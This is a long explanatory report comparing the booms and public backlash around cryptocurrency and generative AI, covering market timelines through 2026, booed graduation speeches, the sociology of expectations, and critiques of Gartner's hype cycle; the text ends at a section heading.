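# Hype and backlash: cryptocurrency and generative AI compared

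## The two booms and the reactions to them

Cryptocurrency and generative artificial intelligence (AI) both grew from specialist interests into worldwide investment booms within about a decade. Cryptocurrencies are digital tokens that people can hold and trade without a bank. Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. Promoters made very large claims for both, and both met a broad backlash. The AI boom began in the same month that the crypto market hit bottom, so the backlash against AI can easily look like a repeat of the one against crypto. On this view, the public heard big promises, watched them fail, and stopped believing whatever the technology industry sold next.

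That story may be partly right, but it combines several different reasons for a backlash. People can turn against a technology because it didn't do what they expected, because they distrust the people selling it, or because they believe the sellers and dislike the future they describe. In the last case, hype (claims and excitement that go beyond what anyone has shown a technology can do) causes trouble because people believe it. The question is which of these explanations the evidence supports for crypto, and which for AI.

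### What the technologies are and what promoters promised

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies, with no central bookkeeper. To transfer coins on Bitcoin, the oldest and largest blockchain, their owner writes a message and signs it with a private key, a number that only the owner should know. Other computers check the signature and make sure that the owner hasn't already spent the coins. Machines called miners then gather valid payments into a block and race to solve a numerical puzzle that can be solved only by trial and error. The winner adds the block to the ledger and receives new coins. Each block contains a short fingerprint of the one before it, so altering an old entry would require redoing the puzzle for every later block. Mining is expensive, in large part because of the electricity it uses, and this expense deters cheating.

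Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, presented it in 2008 as electronic cash that people could send to each other directly. Later promoters promised cheap payments across borders and money beyond the reach of banks and governments. For many buyers, the promise that mattered was that the price would go up.

A non-fungible token (NFT) is a unique blockchain entry that sellers offer as proof of ownership of a digital item. Unlike bitcoins, NFTs are not interchangeable. The entry usually points to a picture stored elsewhere, which anybody can copy, and buying the token doesn't by itself transfer the copyright. Fast Company's *What can the rise and fall—and rebound—of NFTs teach us* describes what else sellers offered. Yuga Labs, the company behind a set of 10,000 cartoon apes called the Bored Ape Yacht Club, sold the NFTs as membership of an exclusive club with merchandise, a private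 chat server and special events. Roham Gharegozlou, whose company Dapper Labs turned clips of basketball games into NFTs, saw a way to bring digital ownership to the enormous fan bases of sports leagues and Disney.

A generative model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, which developers set by training it on examples. A language model predicts the next fragment of a word in a text, and training adjusts its values to make the correct fragment more likely. To write, the finished model produces one fragment, adds it to the text and predicts again. Developers train chatbots further to give useful answers. Many image generators learn to remove noise from pictures, using captions as a guide, and can then turn pure noise into a new picture. Much of the original training material came from writers and artists who were not asked for permission, a complaint that applies however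 well the systems work.

The promises made for generative AI cover far more of life than those made for crypto. Fast Company noted that executives have claimed it will cure cancer, and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt told graduates in May 2026 that it would touch every profession, classroom and hospital. If the promises about crypto had come true, its holders would have become richer and most other people could have carried on as before. Few people worried that NFTs would succeed, though some video game players did because they disliked the idea of a game in which every object had a resale price. If the promises about AI come true, it will be able to do much of the work of the people who hear them, so those who believe the hype may have better reason to object than sceptics do.

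### Crypto from 2017 to 2026

- 2017: Start-ups sold hundreds of new coins directly to the public in "initial coin offerings", often on the strength of a document describing a plan. Bitcoin rose from about $1,000 in January to nearly $20,000 in December.
- 2018: The boom collapsed. Bitcoin ended the year below $4,000, and many of the newer coins lost nearly all their value.
- March 2021: The auction house Christie's sold an NFT of a digital mosaic by the artist Beeple for $69 million. Bored Apes went on sale the next month at about $190, and some later changed hands for hundreds of thousands of dollars. NFT trading for the year reportedly passed $13 billion.
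- May 2022: TerraUSD, a token that its makers had designed to stay worth one dollar, lost its link to the dollar and dragged down its sister coin, Luna. Holders of the two lost roughly $40 billion within days.
- November 2022: FTX, one of the largest crypto exchanges, filed for bankruptcy after customers rushed to withdraw money that it had passed to an affiliated trading firm. A US court later sentenced its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to 25 years in prison for fraud.
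- October 2025: Bitcoin reached a record of about $126,000, after a recovery in which US politics played a part.
- December 2026: Bitcoin fell below $41,000.

The last entry seems to reflect a security scare rather than another verdict on crypto's promises. On 2 December, bitcoin was already 53% below its record, according to *Bitcoin’s Four-Year Cycle* (Belov, 2026). That same day, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged a faster move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, citing recent discoveries by AI laboratories. Anthropic, an AI company, had given a related warning some days earlier. *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that bitcoin dropped by more than ten percent that Thursday, to under $51,000. By early Saturday it was at about half its level of 4 November, according to *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly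 drop since at least 2022* (Inquisitr, 2026). *The Bitcoin Crash Is Showing No Signs Of Abating* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, was at its lowest since the end of 2022. By Monday 7 December, bitcoin had climbed back to about $47,600.

The sellers mainly worried that a machine could forge the signatures that prove who owns a coin, and be used to spend other people's money. Three US agencies said jointly that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", and the exchange Coinbase had said that the research Anthropic announced earlier did not break Bitcoin or Ethereum. ABC News' *Why is bitcoin plunging?* (2026) also reported Deutsche Bank's view that investors were expecting higher interest rates, which tend to lower the price of assets like bitcoin. The bank added that bitcoin was still about 186% above its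 price in early 2023.

A price chart is a poor measure of backlash. The people who sold in December 2026 already held bitcoin, and many seem to have sold because they took claims about AI seriously. Prices also recovered after 2022 without all of the earlier enthusiasm returning. For example, Christie's closed its digital art department in 2025, the year bitcoin reached its record price.

### Generative AI from 2022 to 2026

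- 30 November 2022: OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy.
- January 2023: Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Google and others hurried out chatbots of their own.
- 2023 to 2025: The market value of Nvidia, whose chips train and run most of these systems, passed $1 trillion in 2023 and $5 trillion in October 2025. OpenAI and its partners announced a plan in January 2025 to spend $500 billion on American data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI needs.
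- May 2026: Graduates at several American universities booed speakers who praised AI.
- June 2026: The Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, as Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, reported.
- December 2026: The NSA said that leading AI models had solved some of the hardest open problems in mathematics.

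Crypto's worst year for reputation was 2022, which was also a year of crashes and bankruptcies. Hostility to AI, by contrast, became loud while investors were still putting in large sums and the systems were improving. The AI backlash therefore doesn't fit the familiar hype cycle, in which enthusiasm peaks and the backlash comes only after a crash.

Fast Company compared generative AI with NFTs in 2025 because both industries had prized novelty over usefulness. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had boasted that GPT-5 was like having PhDs in your pocket for every discipline. Merav Ozair, a technology consultant interviewed by Fast Company, called this "false advertising" and thought that a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad revealed nothing about what the model could do. The parallel has held up only in part. Her complaint about GPT-5 may have been fair, but a little over a year later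 the NSA was issuing warnings because of what newer models had done in mathematics. A claim that is hype when someone makes it can become accurate soon afterwards. NFTs did not grow into their hype in this way. Fast Company found that their market had survived by shrinking, with collectors, games and some fashion brands still in it.

The article's other observation has held up better. It noted that many customers mostly want to opt out when companies squeeze AI features into existing products. People who disliked NFTs could choose not to buy them, but AI turns up in software people already use and in advertisements for jobs they need.

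### Four possible targets

A backlash needs an object, and it helps to separate four of them by asking what would satisfy the person complaining.

- The claims. The objection is that the product doesn't do what its sellers said. Honest advertising or a better product would settle it.
- The promoters. The objection is to the people or companies behind the technology, to their motives or their conduct. The same product from someone else might be welcome.
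- The terms of introduction. The objection is to how the technology arrives: without consent or payment, without rules, at the neighbours' expense, or with no way to decline. Better terms would settle it.
- The technology itself. The objection is to the thing working as intended, whoever runs it. Only its absence, or strict limits on it, would do.

The targets of a backlash don't match its causes one to one. A person who fears losing a job may want AI gone, or may want retraining and legislation. Distrust of promoters can start with broken promises or with something unrelated to the product. Protesters usually have several reasons at once, and a reporter may record only one.

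A lawsuit from the end of the NFT boom shows how hard it can be to tell what a backlash against crypto is aimed at. By December 2022 most Bored Apes were worth a fraction of what their owners had paid. That month a class action against Yuga Labs named a string of celebrities and alleged a scheme to inflate interest in the tokens, and their price, through paid endorsements that the celebrities hadn't disclosed as such. The suit formally targeted the promoters, but it can just as easily be read as a complaint about the claims, since the buyers had expected something valuable and now held something that wasn't. They might not have sued over the endorsements if the price had kept rising. The law also affects what plaintiffs say, because courts can weigh undisclosed payment but generally not disappointment. A court dismissed the case in October 2025, but that reveals little about what the buyers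 resented. Hostility to the technology seems the least likely explanation, since these people had wanted NFTs enough to pay for them.

It is also unclear why buyers abandoned NFTs more widely. Ozair recalled that after FTX failed, people decided to stay away from the whole field and wondered whether all NFTs were a scam. That would be distrust carried over from one thing to another, since FTX was an exchange and its failure exposed no fault in NFTs. But the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had been raising interest rates since March 2022, and NFT trading had already fallen 97% that year by the time FTX crashed. Distrust over FTX therefore can't have driven most buyers out, though it may have kept them from coming back.

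### The booed graduation speeches

The best-known example of the backlash against AI is the run of graduation ceremonies in May 2026. The first to be widely reported took place on 8 May at the University of Central Florida, where Gloria Caulfield, a real estate executive, told arts, humanities and communication graduates that AI was the next industrial revolution. The crowd booed, and 404 Media's *Students Boo Commencement Speaker After She Calls AI the ‘Next Industrial Revolution’* recorded a shout of "AI SUCKS!" *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026* (Hollingsworth and Gecker, 2026) reported that the students cheered when Caulfield said AI had played no part in their lives only a few years ago, and jeered again when she said it now fitted in the palm of a hand. The cheer is strong evidence that the students were objecting to AI itself. The next day, at Middle Tennessee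 State University, the record executive Scott Borchetta said that AI was rewriting music production, and when graduates booed, he told them to deal with it.

The third speech, Schmidt's to about 10,000 graduates of the University of Arizona on 15 May, drew the most attention and is the hardest to interpret. Students booed when he spoke about AI and jobs, and again when he said that AI would certainly shape the world. But student groups had planned the protest beforehand. University Herald's *University of Arizona Students Boo Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2026) described flyers urging people to boo or turn their backs, and a petition with more than 1,200 signatures against him as speaker. The organisers objected to his support for large AI projects and also to a lawsuit in which a former partner accuses him of sexual assault and harassment, which he denies. *A Seat on the Rocket Ship*,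 an essay that calls Arizona the messy example of the three, reports that the booing began well before he reached the subject of AI but was loudest whenever he turned to it. The students may have been booing Schmidt himself as well as AI, which is a good reason to doubt the essay's claim that nobody has ever had to wonder what a few thousand booing people mean.

The students whom reporters interviewed criticised at least three of the four targets. Olivia Malone, an Arizona graduate, was complaining about the promoter when she said the speech sounded like "the longest Gemini ad ever" (Gemini is Google's chatbot). She also pointed out that her university discouraged students from using AI and penalised those who did, then invited a champion of it to address them, which is closer to a complaint about terms. Sami Wargo, who booed an Adobe AI evangelist at Marquette University, had applied for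 around 30 jobs without getting one. Many of the advertisements asked for people who could "collaborate with AI", but most of her classes had banned it. Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026) quotes a student who worried about the environment, harm to minority communities and jobs disappearing "without regulation". Another, Kareen Gill, remembered being excited when a chatbot could first write an essay for her, but had since noticed fewer internships and entry-level jobs. She said her generation's concerns went well beyond a first job, and that seeing AI enrich billionaires and deplete the environment had opened their eyes.

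These accounts contain few complaints about unmet promises. Gill objects partly because AI works well enough to answer the phones. The clearest exception comes from Glendale Community College in Arizona, where an automated system that the graduates had never asked for read out the wrong names as they crossed the stage and skipped some of them altogether. The audience booed loudly when the president explained that the reader was a new AI system.

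Other ceremonies help a little in telling the targets apart. The Jerusalem Post's *Google CEO booed at Stanford commencement over Israel contract* reported that students walked out on Google's chief executive over the company's cloud contract with the Israeli government, so an AI company can draw a protest that has little to do with AI products. At Grand Valley State University, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak won a roar of approval by telling graduates that they had AI of their own, "actual intelligence", a scene Mantella (2026) described from the stage in *Graduates cheered Steve Wozniak’s affirmation of humans over AI*. That reception counts against a blanket dislike of technology executives, although Wozniak's popularity or his different message could explain it. At Harvard, the comedian Ronny Chieng told students that their generation's mission was to "destroy AI". General (2026), in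 *Ronny Chieng says what everyone’s thinking about AI at Harvard*, reported loud applause, but students may have been applauding partly because he was funny.

Many of the same students use AI all the time, which is why Fortune (2026) called their attitudes seemingly paradoxical. Their attitudes are less paradoxical if they object to the terms on which AI is being introduced. A student can find a chatbot useful for an essay and still resent a job market in which employers use AI to hire fewer beginners. AI may also have taken some of the blame for a bad year, since unemployment among college graduates aged 22 to 27 had reached its highest level in a dozen years. Chetan Jaiswal, who worked on a Quinnipiac University poll about AI, told NPR that people were "not rejecting AI" and had started asking questions once the initial excitement passed. The shouting in Florida sounded less patient than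 that, but a handful of interviews can't establish what thousands of graduates thought.

The explanations make different predictions, so they are worth testing with better evidence than booing. If broken promises drive the hostility to AI, it should ease as the systems improve. If distrust of the promoters drives it, it should depend on who is speaking and persist even as the product improves. If people fear that the promises will come true, the hostility should grow with every success the industry announces.

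## How inflated claims can turn into opposition: theories and models

The best-known account of what happens after hype is the "hype cycle", a curve introduced in 1995 by Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner. She first used it to warn companies against buying new technology too early, and it became one of Gartner's main products. In *Opinion formation dynamics*, Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler (2019) put the number of hype cycles Gartner produces at around 100 a year, covering about 1,900 technologies.

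People now use "hype cycle" for almost any boom that ends badly, but the curve only shows buyers who get excited and then lose interest, not opponents. Someone who finds a chatbot useless can stop using it, and needs some further reason to boo it, sign a petition or vote against it. Most theories of hype explain disappointment well but don't explain why disappointed people become opponents.

### Gartner's curve

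The curve runs from left to right through five stages:

1. Technology trigger. A breakthrough attracts attention before anyone has shown that it can make money.
2. Peak of inflated expectations. Early users report some successes, and scientists, entrepreneurs and investors let their imaginations run far ahead of what the technology can do.
3. Trough of disillusionment. Technical problems appear, investments fail to pay, companies pull out and interest falls.
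4. Slope of enlightenment. A smaller group of believers works out what the technology is good for, with the help of second- and third-generation products.
5. Plateau of productivity. The benefits become clear and mainstream adoption takes off. The height of the plateau depends on the quality of the technology and the size of its market.

The meaning of the curve's height is less clear. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, point out that it can stand for either expectations or visibility, which can move in opposite directions. When FTX failed, crypto became more visible but people expected less of it, so a curve measuring visibility would rise while one measuring expectations would fall. Shi and Herniman also doubt that one measure can serve for every group. Engineers, investors and the general public may be at different points on the curve at the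 same time.

A deeper objection is that the curve merges two things, which Hashemi and colleagues call hype-driven expectations and technology maturity. The expectations come from people influencing one another, while maturity is how well the technology works. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) describes the curve as a wave of hype laid over an S-shaped line of maturity, which climbs slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Together they produce a peak, a dip and a plateau. The left half of Gartner's curve therefore mostly reflects social influence, and the right half mostly engineering. How the two interact should determine how fast and how violent a boom and bust will be, but researchers have barely worked this out. Anyone who sees only the combined curve can't tell whether a fall means that engineering progress has stalled or that the public has lost interest.

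Shi and Herniman's combined picture puts most of the rise and fall before the main wave of adoption begins. That order suits a technology that stays in the laboratory for years, but it fits ChatGPT poorly. The public could use ChatGPT from the day OpenAI released it, and expectations of AI have grown alongside everyday experience of it.

Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon report in *Technology hypes* (2023) that the science and technology scholar Arie Rip called the hype cycle curve a "folk theory". The curve has little theory or evidence behind it, but it looks scientific, which lends authority to claims about the future. Few technologies seem to go through all of its stages. The stages are still useful names for moods that do occur, but they don't justify predictions that AI must now be due for its trough.

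### How a promise becomes an obligation

Sociologists have asked the more basic question of why promises about technology have any effect at all. Researchers in the "sociology of expectations" study statements about the future as tools that people use in the present. Van Lente (1993) argued in *Promising technology* that people convert promises into requirements, which is still the field's central claim. He studied a research project at the company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology, and the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. At AKZO, expectations shaped the research agenda and protected the project.

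Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe how a promise leads to a funded project and is then revised. Somebody offers a vague picture of a possible world. Others find it attractive and ask what the technology would have to do to bring it about. The answers become a list of requirements that justifies funding and a project, which gives researchers a "protected space" to work in. As results come in, people adjust the promise and repeat the process. The gap between promise and performance may shrink each time, though Borup and Konrad note that it doesn't always.

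With ordinary consumer products, the gap between promise and delivery is usually small because delivery follows soon after the promise. Generative AI is both a product people can use now and a promise about the future. A customer can test today's chatbot in a minute, but nobody can test the claim that a later version will cure cancer. People can therefore be pleased with the product and disbelieve the promise, or believe the promise and be annoyed by the product.

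Once people treat a promise about a technology as a requirement, they expect others to help fulfil it. If AI is going to transform every business, someone has to build the data centres, find the electricity and retrain the staff, and holding back starts to look irresponsible. OpenAI's $500 billion building plan is still a promise, and most of the people who will live near the buildings had no part in accepting it. They may have good reason to object years before anyone knows whether the promise will come true, so hype can produce opposition without disappointing anyone.

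In *The social dynamics of expectations*, Konrad (2006) used the cases of electronic commerce and interactive television to examine why so many different kinds of people adopt high expectations and then abandon them so suddenly. As Shi and Herniman summarise her argument, a widely shared expectation becomes a social fact. People take it for granted and plan around it, and it gives firms with little else in common a shared point of reference. For example, a shopkeeper in the late 1990s might have privately doubted that people would buy shoes online. If suppliers, investors and rivals all acted as though people would, those doubts would have made little practical difference, because a shop with no plan for the internet would have looked out of date.

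Shared expectations also help to explain the collapse. Konrad found that people interpret a project's results in light of the expectations it was testing. While hopes are high, they treat a failed trial as an early problem that can be fixed. If related projects then disappoint, a rival technology looks better, or the financial markets turn, they take the same failure as proof that the technology was never going to work. Many people who joined because others were joining now leave because others are leaving. Borup and Konrad describe how expectations lose, more or less suddenly, their power to motivate and coordinate people.

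Expectations can recover, in the old form or a new one, and collapse again, as they have more than once with crypto. Shi and Herniman write that since 2008 its adopters have seen it as, among other things, a substitute for state currencies, a vehicle for secure commerce, and a path to true democracy. Each of these hopes could fail separately, and a believer who gave up on one could move to another.

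Nearly all of this research is about hope. Borup and Konrad mention threats and risks as "negative expectations", but in 2004 they thought most fields had more positive expectations than negative ones. However, the mechanism doesn't require hope. A shared fear can also bring together people who have little else in common, and it can exceed what the evidence supports.

### Why promoters exaggerate when they know better

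A field can fill up with inflated claims even if everyone in it privately knows better. Some promoters are surely dishonest or deluded, but they need not be the only cause of hype.

Suppose two start-ups ask the same investor for money, and the investor can't test their claims. If one is modest and the other boasts, the boaster gets the money. If both boast, neither gains an advantage, and both have made promises they can't keep. They would do better if both were modest, but a start-up that is modest alone loses the money. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when nobody is fooled.

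Bareis and colleagues report that scientists readily reject certain visions among themselves but still use them to win money or legitimacy from politicians. Time pressure makes this worse, because attention soon moves on and a researcher who waits until she is sure may find that the money has gone elsewhere. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) likewise describes people joining in opportunistically while expectations are briefly high, and adds that hype always benefits some and harms others. Those who join can get stuck, because organisations that have to deliver on a bold claim find it hard to admit what Bareis and colleagues, borrowing a phrase, call "uncomfortable knowledge".

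Investors don't have to believe the claims either. Hashemi and colleagues recall the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared investing to a beauty contest in which the judges try to guess what average opinion will expect average opinion to be. Someone who thinks a coin is worthless can sensibly buy it if she expects others to pay more next month. So changes in a coin's price are weak evidence of whether people believe the promises.

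Whoever exaggerates gets the benefits, but the harm is spread more widely. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) gave the example of clinical biotechnology, including gene therapies, where people had argued fiercely about whether the promises would come true. They wrote that failed expectations had in some cases severely damaged the credibility of professions, institutions and industry. By the time expectations fail, the company that exaggerated may have spent its investors' money, and more careful companies in the same field lose credibility along with it.

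### A model in which delay causes the crash

Hashemi and colleagues modelled the rise and fall of expectations using queuing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. They left out the quality of the technology and modelled only how people exchange opinions.

In one model, the number of reports in a public pool, N, measures collective expectations about a new technology. The more reports the pool holds, the stronger the incentive to adopt the technology. New reports arrive at an average rate λ, and every one is enthusiastic when it arrives. Experts take out and read the report that has waited longest. Together they read at an average rate μ, which is higher than λ. Their next step depends on how long the report has waited.

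- If it has waited for less than a time T, it is still enthusiastic. The experts put a fresh enthusiastic report back in its place, so the pool doesn't shrink.
- If it has waited for longer than T, it has turned sceptical. The experts throw it away, and the pool shrinks by one.

The waiting period represents the time people need to learn more and discover shortcomings. In the general version of the model, a report becomes more likely to turn sceptical as it ages. The fixed limit T simplifies this to make the model easy to solve. A sceptical report never becomes enthusiastic again.

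At first the pool is almost empty, so the experts get to each report quickly. Every report they read goes back into the pool, so N grows at the rate λ. A report that joins behind N others waits for a time N/μ, which is longer than T once N passes μT. From then on, every report that joins the pool will have turned sceptical by the time anyone reads it.

Nobody notices yet, because the experts are still working through the older, enthusiastic reports at the front of the line, which takes them a further time T. Meanwhile, the pool grows to (μ + λ)T. The experts then reach the sceptical reports, which are grouped together in the line, and discard them one after another. The pool now loses reports at rate μ and gains them only at rate λ.

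The delay also makes the fall overshoot. As the pool shrinks, waits get shorter, and new reports will again reach the experts in time. But they are queued behind many sceptical ones, so N falls well below μT before it turns, and bottoms out at λT. The drop from peak to trough is μT. The fall takes μT/(μ − λ) and the next climb takes μT/λ, so the time from one peak to the next is the sum of the two.

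The numbers in this table were invented for this report as an illustration and describe no real technology. Ten reports arrive each week, the experts read thirty, and a report turns sceptical after ten weeks.

| Week | Reports in the pool | What is happening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The first enthusiastic reports arrive |
| 30 | 300 | New reports now face a ten-week wait, long enough to turn sceptical |
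| 40 | 400 | Peak: the experts reach the first sceptical reports |
| 45 | 300 | Waits for new reports drop below ten weeks again |
| 55 | 100 | Trough: the experts clear the last of the sceptical reports |
| 85 | 400 | Second peak |

The first rise in mood takes 40 weeks, and the fall takes only 15. The mood is still improving between weeks 30 and 40, although the experts will eventually reject every report added to the pool in those weeks.

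The fall looks like a verdict on the technology, and Hashemi and colleagues do describe the waiting as a process that uncovers flaws. In the equations, though, scepticism depends on time and nothing else. A cure for cancer and a worthless coin would go through the same peak and the same trough if information about them moved at the same speeds. The second peak tells us just as little, since nothing about the technology has changed by week 85. (Hashemi and colleagues use only one swing to represent a hype cycle, but the underlying queue goes on swinging for ever.)

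The result also depends on experts reading the oldest report first, whereas people following the news tend to read the newest first. If the experts always took the newest report, they would find it enthusiastic and put it back, the sceptical ones would lie unread at the bottom, and the pool would never stop growing. The model is therefore best taken as showing only that enthusiasm can collapse suddenly without a scandal or new evidence, because a lag between opinions going stale and people noticing can be enough.

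The rest of the paper is about how soon an investor could detect the turn. Reports arrive unevenly, so a slow week may mean nothing. The earlier an investor wants to be warned of the peak, the more false alarms they have to accept. Commentators who announce that AI hype has peaked face the same trade-off, though they usually lose less if they are wrong.

### What a recovery can prove

Hashemi and colleagues did not try to explain the right-hand side of Gartner's curve, where expectations recover and settle. In *Mirage of maturity*, Akiyama, Long and Yoshida (2026) find that social dynamics alone can generate the whole curve, including the slope of enlightenment, regardless of how mature or widespread the technology is. Expectations can therefore recover without any improvement in the technology, and onlookers could mistake that recovery for engineering progress.

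*Modeling Hype*, also from 2026, produces a similar curve from different causes. Its system dynamics model tracks how a technology's performance, people's expectations, media attention and adoption affect one another over time. Media attention pushes expectations above performance, and adoption slows when the technology disappoints. But developers keep learning and firms reinvest, by an amount that depends on adoption, so the technology improves until it nears the limit of what is possible, and adoption picks up again. The depth and timing of the trough depend strongly on how readily the media respond, how slowly people adjust their expectations and how fast developers learn. The simulations are preliminary and have not yet been calibrated against evidence from real industries.

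In one of these models, sentiment recovers only if the technology improves, while in the other it can recover without any improvement. A recovery in sentiment therefore doesn't prove that the technology improved, any more than a slump proves that it failed. For example, we can't tell from Bitcoin's climb to its record price alone whether crypto had become any better as electronic cash. We would need to know how many people pay for things with it and how much those payments cost them.

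The puzzle with AI is the opposite, because Americans have become more worried as the systems have improved. In *Modeling Hype*, better performance raises expectations, while in the purely social models performance has no effect on expectations. None of these models includes people who become more hostile because the technology is improving.

### Four routes from a claim to opposition

A fuller account has to include such people. A large claim can lead to opposition in at least four ways, and the models above cover only part of one.

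Some opposition begins when people try a product, or put money into it, and get less than the sellers led them to expect. Experiments on consumers suggest that their disappointment depends on the size of the shortfall as well as the quality of the product. Disappointed people normally leave, but they are more likely to turn into opponents if leaving is difficult or impossible, perhaps because they have lost their savings or their employer has installed the product on every office computer.

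**The promoters lose trust.** Bareis and colleagues describe extreme mistrust, in which listeners take every statement about the future as a performance for profit or power. A promoter then gains nothing by telling the truth. Even a warning that the product may be dangerous sounds like a boast about its power. Broken promises can cause this mistrust, but so can a fraud trial or an unpopular government contract.

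**Distrust carries over from an earlier technology.** People remember old promises when they hear new ones. *A Sociology of Expectations* uses the phrase "retrospecting prospects" in its subtitle for looking back at what people once expected. Such memories are a reasonable guide if the same people are selling the new technology in the same way, but not if the likeness is superficial. They also don't always have much effect. The collapse of the start-up coins in 2018 did not prevent the NFT boom three years later, even though those two had far more in common than crypto and AI have. Anyone who explains hostility to AI by memories of crypto therefore needs to explain why those memories did so little to protect people from the next crypto boom.

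**People can oppose a technology because they believe its promise and fear it.** This can happen even if nobody has misled them and the product hasn't disappointed anyone. Promoters supply much of the evidence for this fear when they predict that AI will soon do most office work.

The routes lead to different predictions:

| Route | When hostility should rise | Users and non-users | Reasons people should give |
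|---|---|---|---|
| The promise fails | After people have tried the product or lost money on it; it should ease if the product improves | Strongest among users who expected a lot; most non-users indifferent | It doesn't work, or it wasn't worth the money |
| The promoters lose trust | After scandals and broken commitments; it can last even if the product improves | Present in both groups, and varies more with the company or speaker than with use | Greed and dishonesty, often with names attached |
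| Distrust carries over | From the launch, before the new technology has had time to fail; it should fade with experience | Strongest among non-users whom the earlier technology hurt or annoyed | Comparisons with the earlier technology and the people who sold it |
| People believe the promise and fear it | With each success and each confident forecast; no crash needed | Strongest among those with most to lose; use may add to it by showing what the technology can do | Jobs, loss of control, the kind of society that would result |

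These predictions are harder to test than they look in the table. A better chatbot might reassure people who were disappointed by the last version and alarm people who hoped it would fail. A survey that reports only the average could then show no change. Comparing users with non-users is risky too, because people choose whether to use AI. People who hate AI will avoid it, so hostility may be the reason non-users don't use it. It would be better to follow the same people over several years, or to give access to a randomly chosen half of them.

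The reasons people give for opposing a technology are useful but not always complete. It is easier to tell colleagues that AI doesn't work than to admit being afraid that it will replace you. Some objections don't arise from inflated claims, such as an artist's complaint that her pictures were used to train a model, or a neighbour's complaint about noise from a bitcoin mine.

One common kind of worker doesn't fit neatly into any row of the table. She thinks that a chatbot can't do her job properly, but she still expects to lose the job because her employer thinks that it can. She is afraid rather than disappointed, since she never believed the promise herself, but she will sound disappointed if an interviewer asks her about AI, because she will say that it doesn't work. Her hostility should rise as employers adopt AI, whether or not the systems improve, and more honest advertising would help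 her only if it changed her employer's mind. Crypto put far fewer people in this position, since its sceptics could mostly ignore it.

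## What earlier technologies did after the peak

People who say that AI is due for its trough are claiming that technologies have usually gone through one. Writing for Gartner, Linden and Fenn (2003) made a stronger claim in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, that most technologies "inevitably" follow the pattern. Anyone can test this against Gartner's old annual charts of emerging technologies, which show where its analysts placed technologies that have since succeeded or vanished.

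### Counting the technologies that followed the curve

In 2016, the venture capitalist Michael Mullany looked for a test of Gartner's Hype Cycle, couldn't find one and did his own. For *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles*, he reviewed all seventeen of Gartner's emerging-technology charts from 2000 to 2016. He found that few of the technologies listed had gone through anything like the full cycle, and that Gartner had missed most of the important technologies of those years while they were new. He concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle". The Velcro City blog post *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* quotes this line with approval.

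The technologies on the first chart, from 1995, had different fates. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, became so common that people rarely remark on it now. Emergent computing dropped out of public view. Speech recognition had looked almost ready but took decades more to mature.

Mullany blamed memory for making the curve feel right even though it is so often wrong. People are surrounded by the technologies that succeeded and forget the others, and they unconsciously remember their own predictions as better than they were. The crypto critic David Gerard, who quotes this explanation, adds that the smartphone first appeared on Gartner's chart in 2006, already on the "slope of enlightenment", without having appeared at the peak.

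Academic researchers reached a similar conclusion in the same year. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) searched Gartner's own technology databases for evidence of hype cycles and found results that didn't fit the firm's reports. Peaks, disappointments and recoveries do still occur, and the researchers suggested adding them to the ordinary models of how technologies grow and age, without assuming that every technology goes through all three.

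The Economist estimated in August 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use. It also estimated that six in ten of those that fall into the trough of despondency never recover. If both figures describe the same set of technologies, only about half fell into the trough, because the four in ten that recovered make up the fifth that completed the cycle. Many of the rest came into wide use without these swings in sentiment.

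*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Truong, 2025) cites a contrary result, a 2020 analysis of 151 emerging technologies in which most did move through all five stages of Gartner's hype cycle. But that analysis relied on where Gartner's analysts had placed the technologies, on a chart that only has room for positions along the curve. An analyst who believes in the curve will tend to move an entry a little further along it each year.

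Gartner's lists are a poor sample for other reasons too. Gartner (2025) narrows about 2,000 technologies to a short "must-know" list for executives, who mostly want to know about things people are already excited about, so the list makes peaks look more common than they are. Entries also disappear from one year to the next without explanation, and a missing entry may have failed, become too ordinary to mention, or changed its name. One expert interviewed for The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’* said that names sometimes change as a technology emerges from the trough, and that a cycle can take anywhere from 10 to 30 years. If he is right, Mullany's seventeen charts were too few to show the slowest technologies completing the cycle, and some of the apparent failures in them may only have been late, though a prediction that allows 30 years for a recovery is very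 hard to prove wrong.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often technologies recover, but the available counts don't support treating a slump as a sign of future success. Gerard complains that Bitcoin's advocates cite the hype curve as such a sign whenever the price falls. He points out that in the trough they have no evidence that their technology will recover.

Gartner's placements of crypto on its hype cycle were of little use to investors. In 2014 the firm counted cryptocurrencies among the technologies that had peaked over the past year, according to CMSWire's *Gartner Names 7 Hype Cycle Technologies*. A bitcoin then cost about $500. The start-up coins, the NFT boom and a record price some 250 times higher all came later. Two years later blockchain was rapidly approaching its own peak, as Bushell-Embling (2016) reported in *Machine learning, blockchain reaching peak hype*, and by 2019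 Gartner was publishing a separate hype cycle for blockchain alone. NFTs joined the firm's list of emerging technologies in 2021, the year of their boom. Gartner could fairly reply that it tracks usefulness to businesses and has never tried to forecast prices, but most people who bought crypto were hoping the price would rise.

### Booms that ended in disappointment

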